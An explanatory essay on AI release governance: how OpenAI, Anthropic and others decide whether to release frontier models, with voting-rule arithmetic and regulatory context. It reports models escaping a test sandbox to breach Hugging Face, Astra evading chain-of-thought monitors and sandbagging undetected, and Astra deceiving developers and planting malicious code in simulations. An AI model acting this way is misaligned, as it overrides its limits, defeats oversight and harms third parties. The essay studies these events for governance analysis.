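If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model that anyone can use to plan an attack, a company that refuses to give the same help may protect nobody. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what others' releases have already created.

A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements for a dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew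 criticism.

Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer is a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective, while letting through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. The effect on overall risk is also hard to measure, because an attacker may gain little from a second model that can do the same things as the first, but a great deal from one that is more capable or makes different mistakes.

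Under OpenAI's framework, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group must also consider the baseline risk from other firms' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's release could influence a routine recommendation without a public announcement, because the rule about announcements is in the separate clause on lowering the required level.

OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another showed signs of critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way in August. The clause on marginal risk may change as a result.

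Anthropic has gone further in tying its commitments to what others do. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer commits the company to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who led the rewrite, adds that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

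Anthropic attaches conditions to such arguments. When it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its protections with competitors' in its published risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, approval by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy is no longer enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve the report, which adds two approvers when a company has most reason to persuade itself that it should go ahead.

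Other commitments in the policy depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to release is greatest, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it.

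The argument from marginal risk is sound when the other release has already happened and nobody can reverse it. It becomes circular when companies rely on forecasts of each other's releases. Suppose a kind of model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe if either of two companies releases it, and the chance is still 10% if both do. Each company expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own release adds no risk. Both then release, and neither counts any of the 10% as its own. OpenAI's requirement to confirm what the other developer has done gives some protection against this.

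A shared limit would help more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the scientist, Jakob Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars. Such slowdowns would resemble the microbiologists' pause of 1974, but AI companies have far more money at stake and more competitors to persuade.

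### Approvals in series and in parallel

An outside body can work in series with the company, as a further check, or in parallel, as another way to get approval. In the next table, each body has seven members and requires five votes. The columns for shared evidence assume that in 10% of cases the outside body simply reaches the company's decision, because it relies on the same tests.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models approved, independent | Dangerous models approved, some shared evidence | Safe models approved, independent | Safe models approved, some shared evidence |
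|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 2.9% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Company and outside body in series | 0.08% | 0.36% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Company and outside body in parallel | 5.7% | 5.4% | 97.8% | 96.5% |

At a cost ratio of 300, two independent bodies in series have an average loss of 0.27 per model, compared with 1.00 for the company alone. No voting rule among the company's seven members could achieve a loss this low. If the two bodies share evidence in one case out of ten, false approvals more than quadruple, but the average loss rises only to 0.34. Two bodies in parallel have a loss of 1.72, which is worse than the company alone.

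The protection shrinks if the company can choose which outside body reviews its model. Suppose it can submit a model to five outside bodies, one after another, until one approves. If all five judge independently, the share of dangerous models that pass both the company and an outside body rises from 0.08% to 0.39%. Naming one body in advance, or disclosing every refusal to the other bodies, removes most of the company's advantage.

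Outside reviewers of AI models do not always have the power to approve or reject. OpenAI promises independent evaluation of models that it thinks need deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports in certain cases, but the reviewers publish comments instead of voting. They can ask questions, but they mostly judge evidence that the company has gathered. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate, so that both the company and an outside party would have to approve.

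Requiring such a check of every developer would do more than any one company's caution. If five companies each had a dangerous model and each required five votes, the chance that at least one model would be released is 13.6%. If each model also needed approval from an independent outside body, the chance would be 0.4%, or 1.8% with the shared evidence in the table. But a national regulator can block only the companies it governs. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws can create a new unilateralist's curse among nations, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

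## How AI developers decide on releases

The seven staff decide by counting votes, but as far as outsiders can tell, no leading AI developer decides on releases that way. Executives usually decide after others in the company have reviewed the test results. The table shows who takes part at six developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are based on the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

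| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can block or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, and the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare a risk report | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy approve the report | The board, and in one kind of case the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
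| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case | A governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not published |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Senior decision-makers | Not published |
| xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not published |

None of the six developers has published the number of votes that a release needs, whereas the number of governments that must agree before the European Union approves a weedkiller is public. Outsiders can't tell whether the members of Google DeepMind's "council" vote, seek consensus or leave the decision to a chair. xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, but didn't name anyone who approves a release.

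### OpenAI's advisers

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a decision on a new model goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and report the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability. It can ask for slower tests first, such as trials with human experts.
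3. If the model has reached either level, staff describe how it could lead to severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent that.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or proposes stronger ones.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

The group that advises OpenAI's leadership on releases cannot block a decision. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. In a group of seven, the chair could recommend releasing a model that the other six members opposed. The chief executive could release it even if all seven opposed it. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it, by prolonging the discussion to block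 a decision.

This clause has a sensible purpose, since advisers who could postpone their advice forever would in effect hold a veto, and leaders sometimes have to act quickly, for instance to withdraw a model. But it also means that OpenAI requires no yes votes from its advisers. The short terms weaken them further, because leaders can replace a member they find obstructive the following year without dismissing anybody.

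OpenAI promises to keep a record of its advisory group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish how many advisers objected, or whether the chief executive followed their advice.

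The advisers also depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The 2025 framework appears to be the latest published version, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new laws. The second document contains no voting rule and refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how the company decides on releases.

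The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal framework's definition of catastrophe covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would meet the legal definition but not the Preparedness Framework's, so two reviewers using different definitions could disagree about the same model.

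### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's strongest formal check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the commercial company's controlling body. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve a safety framework with clear criteria for launching models. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorized the committee to go beyond such criteria. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

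The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, quotes him as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." Kolter thought the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever used them, because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release.

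The committee had four members in November 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), joined in September 2026, which makes five if nobody has left. OpenAI has not published how many of them must agree to halt a release. The foundation is a Delaware corporation. Unless the organisation has set another rule, a Delaware board committee can generally act by a majority of the members present, provided that most members attend. Under that default rule, two members could halt a release if only three of the five attended.

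The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose the chief executive and the five committee members are each as reliable as the seven staff in the earlier examples, and all six judge independently. The chief executive alone would release 30% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. The committee would then halt some of these releases.

| Votes needed to halt, out of 5 | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
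|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 59% |
| 3 (majority) | 4.9% | 75% |
| 4 | 14% | 79% |
| 5 | 25% | 80% |

If any one of the five members could halt a release, about one dangerous model in 1,400 would get through. If all five had to agree to halt it, one in four would get through. Requiring unanimity weakens the committee here because the default is release. When the committee had four members, a majority also took three votes, so a two-two tie would have let the release go ahead. Under majority rule with the same error rates, 10.4% of dangerous models would get through a four-member committee, compared with 4.9% for five members.

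Real committee members probably protect the public less than the table suggests, because they rely largely on the company's own tests and have to learn about a problem in time to act. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but OpenAI does not promise to wait for its approval before every release.

Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board and may be "dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter does not sit on that board, and Christiano attends its meetings without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the new member estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. Someone with those beliefs is unlikely to approve a dangerous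 model. Christiano also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results it can verify. Because the committee is confidential, outsiders can verify little of what it does.

Legal authority may also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors objected, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if directors stopped the release of a dangerous model. Halting one product is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and the agreement with California gives the committee outside backing, but the outcome in 2023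 may still deter its members from using their authority.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's procedures faced their hardest test in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Under the 2025 framework, a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet specified any, and expected to update the framework before a model became that capable.

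Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that on 18 August OpenAI said its Astra model might be Critical and that its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The company had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

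OpenAI appears to have decided what to require of a Critical model in the same weeks that it judged whether Astra met those requirements. It had no independent committee to set the standard before seeing the results, so the people who set it knew which model had to pass.

OpenAI had evidence for its decision. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding computer system instead of solving their assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra did in none.

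A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added programs that watch for misuse and stop suspicious activity, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. When testers told it to underperform on evaluations, it could do so undetected. OpenAI had seen this mostly when it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and it found Astra better behaved overall.

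This also weakens the favourable results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the monitors relied on its written reasoning, part of the drop could have come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning. Adding advisers would not have resolved how much of the drop reflected better behaviour.

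Separate evidence came 25 days after the release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into shared projects. The tests were simulations, and Astra often seemed to detect this. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

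The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, so both sets of results may be right. But a committee that had seen both would have had much more reason for concern than one that had seen only OpenAI's. It is still uncertain whether the release was a false approval.

### Who decided on the three Astra models?

OpenAI has not publicly named the person who approved GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. The company's announcements describe only what "we" believe and do not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or any review by the board's committee.

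OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, shortly before its planned October release. According to Jackson, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deception and to exceeding its instructions. The company said it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain's explanation doesn't show who made the decision. The advisers may have recommended against release, the committee may have threatened to halt it, or Altman may have acted alone.

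The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse to release a model even when refusing is expensive. The news broke the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some customers promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson answers the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity by saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But one refusal doesn't show how many similar models the company would approve.

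By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after cancelling the model's predecessor. Again, the public does not know who approved the release. Willison (2026) noted that the model scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, so OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic when it released the model.

OpenAI had said that it would build future versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 is one of them, OpenAI was partly reconsidering a model it had already rejected when it approved GPT-6.2. It is especially hard to confirm that such a model has really been fixed, because models in this family can hide their abilities from testers.

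### Anthropic's directors, trustees and founders

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a risk report needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval only if it relies heavily on competitors' releases. The trust's main power is otherwise to choose members of Anthropic's board.

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders kept 50.1% of the votes in such elections after the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. The trust's four directors can therefore outvote the founders' three if all four vote together. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of siding with the founders on a disputed release, all four would vote against the founders only 66% of the time.

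The power to replace directors also works slowly. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous, they might have to appoint new directors, who would have to overrule or replace the chief executive. That could change the company's conduct over a year, but it would do little about a release planned for the following week. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees.

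The prospectus for the flotation did not make clear who makes the final decision to release a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier had found no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Shareholders could look up how many votes the founders had in electing a director, but not how many votes are needed to release a model that might help terrorists.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No law required either decision, and the company can reverse both at its own discretion. It is unclear from the announcement whether the board or the trust pressed for the pause, approved it or was only told about it.

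### Dangerous models that stay inside

A committee that refuses a public release may leave the model running inside the company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were taking a test of their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, when they escaped their isolated environment. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's research systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and a vote on release would not have prevented the attack.

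OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model, Constantin reports. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its most capable models. The monitoring system checks every piece of text a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI now also evaluates a model's alignment before its staff can use it, and can block that use.

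Training a model, letting it run programs, letting employees rely on it and releasing it are separate decisions, each with its own errors. A company that holds a single meeting about release has already made the first three, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day GPT-6.1's cancellation became public, argues that developers should need written safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI hopes such documents will become "safety cases", structured arguments about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies write. It is still working on the framework.

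If that practice became common, a committee could vote at several points in a model's life, and rejecting the model at the start would leave much less to undo. But that first vote would concern a model that did not yet exist, so the committee would have to rely on forecasts of what training would produce. OpenAI's underestimate of the Hugging Face model suggests that such forecasts can be badly wrong.

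### What governments require

OpenAI did not need approval from any American or European authority to release GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) describes the American procedure. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval.

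Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had looked at Astra and asked for no changes. This is somewhat reassuring, since officials could have raised an alarm. But they could not have blocked the release, and the public doesn't know what they tested, how long they had or what would have made them object. If a review takes longer than the 30 days allowed, the release goes ahead by default.

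On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate advanced AI models. It can start an evaluation if a company's documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alert, and it can demand access to the model or its source code. The Next Web points out that these powers apply once a model is on the market. The Commission can therefore discover a false approval and act on it, but it does not decide whether a model is released.

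Under its legal framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. It checks every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European compliance. Written conditions give reviewers grounds for reopening an approval, but reviewers can use them to stop the first release only if they also have the power to refuse it.

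Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three states requires an official to approve a model before release. Their laws can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but the company still decides who votes on a release and how many votes are enough.

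### Outside assessors

Outside reviewers can supply separate evidence without having a vote. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. They examine the company's safeguards and monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements cover access to a secure workplace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes with the company and publication of the findings.

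Working inside the company lets assessors examine how the monitors work, not only their results, which helps with the problem Astra raised. It can also make the assessors less independent. People who share an office with the developers may adopt their assumptions, and an organisation that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism. Rules on conflicts of interest and publication address part of this, but a chief executive can still release the model after a damning assessment.

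Another approach is to check companies against common standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports a project called Appia, which would turn broad standards into criteria that third parties can test. Common criteria make it harder for a company to choose the most lenient reviewer, but an error in the criteria can affect every company that uses them.

### Who should decide?

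The case for letting companies decide is that the people who trained a model understand it best and can stop a release the same afternoon. Company discretion worked when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that no private company should make such a decision, because the best model on the market earns the most money and a cautious developer loses customers to a bolder one. Jackson also distrusts OpenAI in particular because it repeatedly failed to contain its models and was slow to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

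An independent board could keep some of the company's knowledge while removing part of the financial pressure. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company would have to make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. Most of these are public for OpenAI's committee, but how it makes decisions is not. It is also unclear whether the committee has enough resources. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic in 2025, provided the committee could hire its own staff (quoted by O'Brien). Without staff, its five part-time directors have to rely on the reports they are supposed to check.

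Companies can also quickly dissolve the boards they create. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. A board that the company can abolish has less power than its charter suggests, whatever its voting rule. California's agreement with OpenAI gives the company's safety committee more protection than Google's council had.

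Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A public authority would not lose sales by refusing, and it could apply one standard to every company in its country. It would probably know less about each model than its developer, though, and like the experts who advise on drugs, its officials would expect more blame for a disaster than for delaying cures. A government might also approve a model too readily for fear of falling behind another country. The default would again need care, because if the law let a company release its model whenever the regulator missed a deadline, a shortage of inspectors would allow models to be released without a decision.

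In October 2026, OpenAI called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, but it did not propose in that passage that they be able to block a release. The Next Web reports that Pachocki signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. OpenAI has also written that technical work within individual companies will not be enough, and that developers need shared standards on when to slow down or stop.

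The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a joint body to set such standards by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. These rivals have expert staff and could agree on rules faster than a legislature, but they could also choose rules that suit themselves or that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

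Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a board that was supposed to review risky releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to the *New York Times* in 2024, adding that the board had later approved the model. A joint board needs a way to learn of releases in advance and a penalty for members that don't wait for its review.

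A body that sets standards for three companies also needs its own voting rule. If all three had to agree, the least cautious company could block any standard, leaving none in place. If two votes were enough, the other two could adopt a stricter standard over its objection, but a company that had joined voluntarily could then leave.
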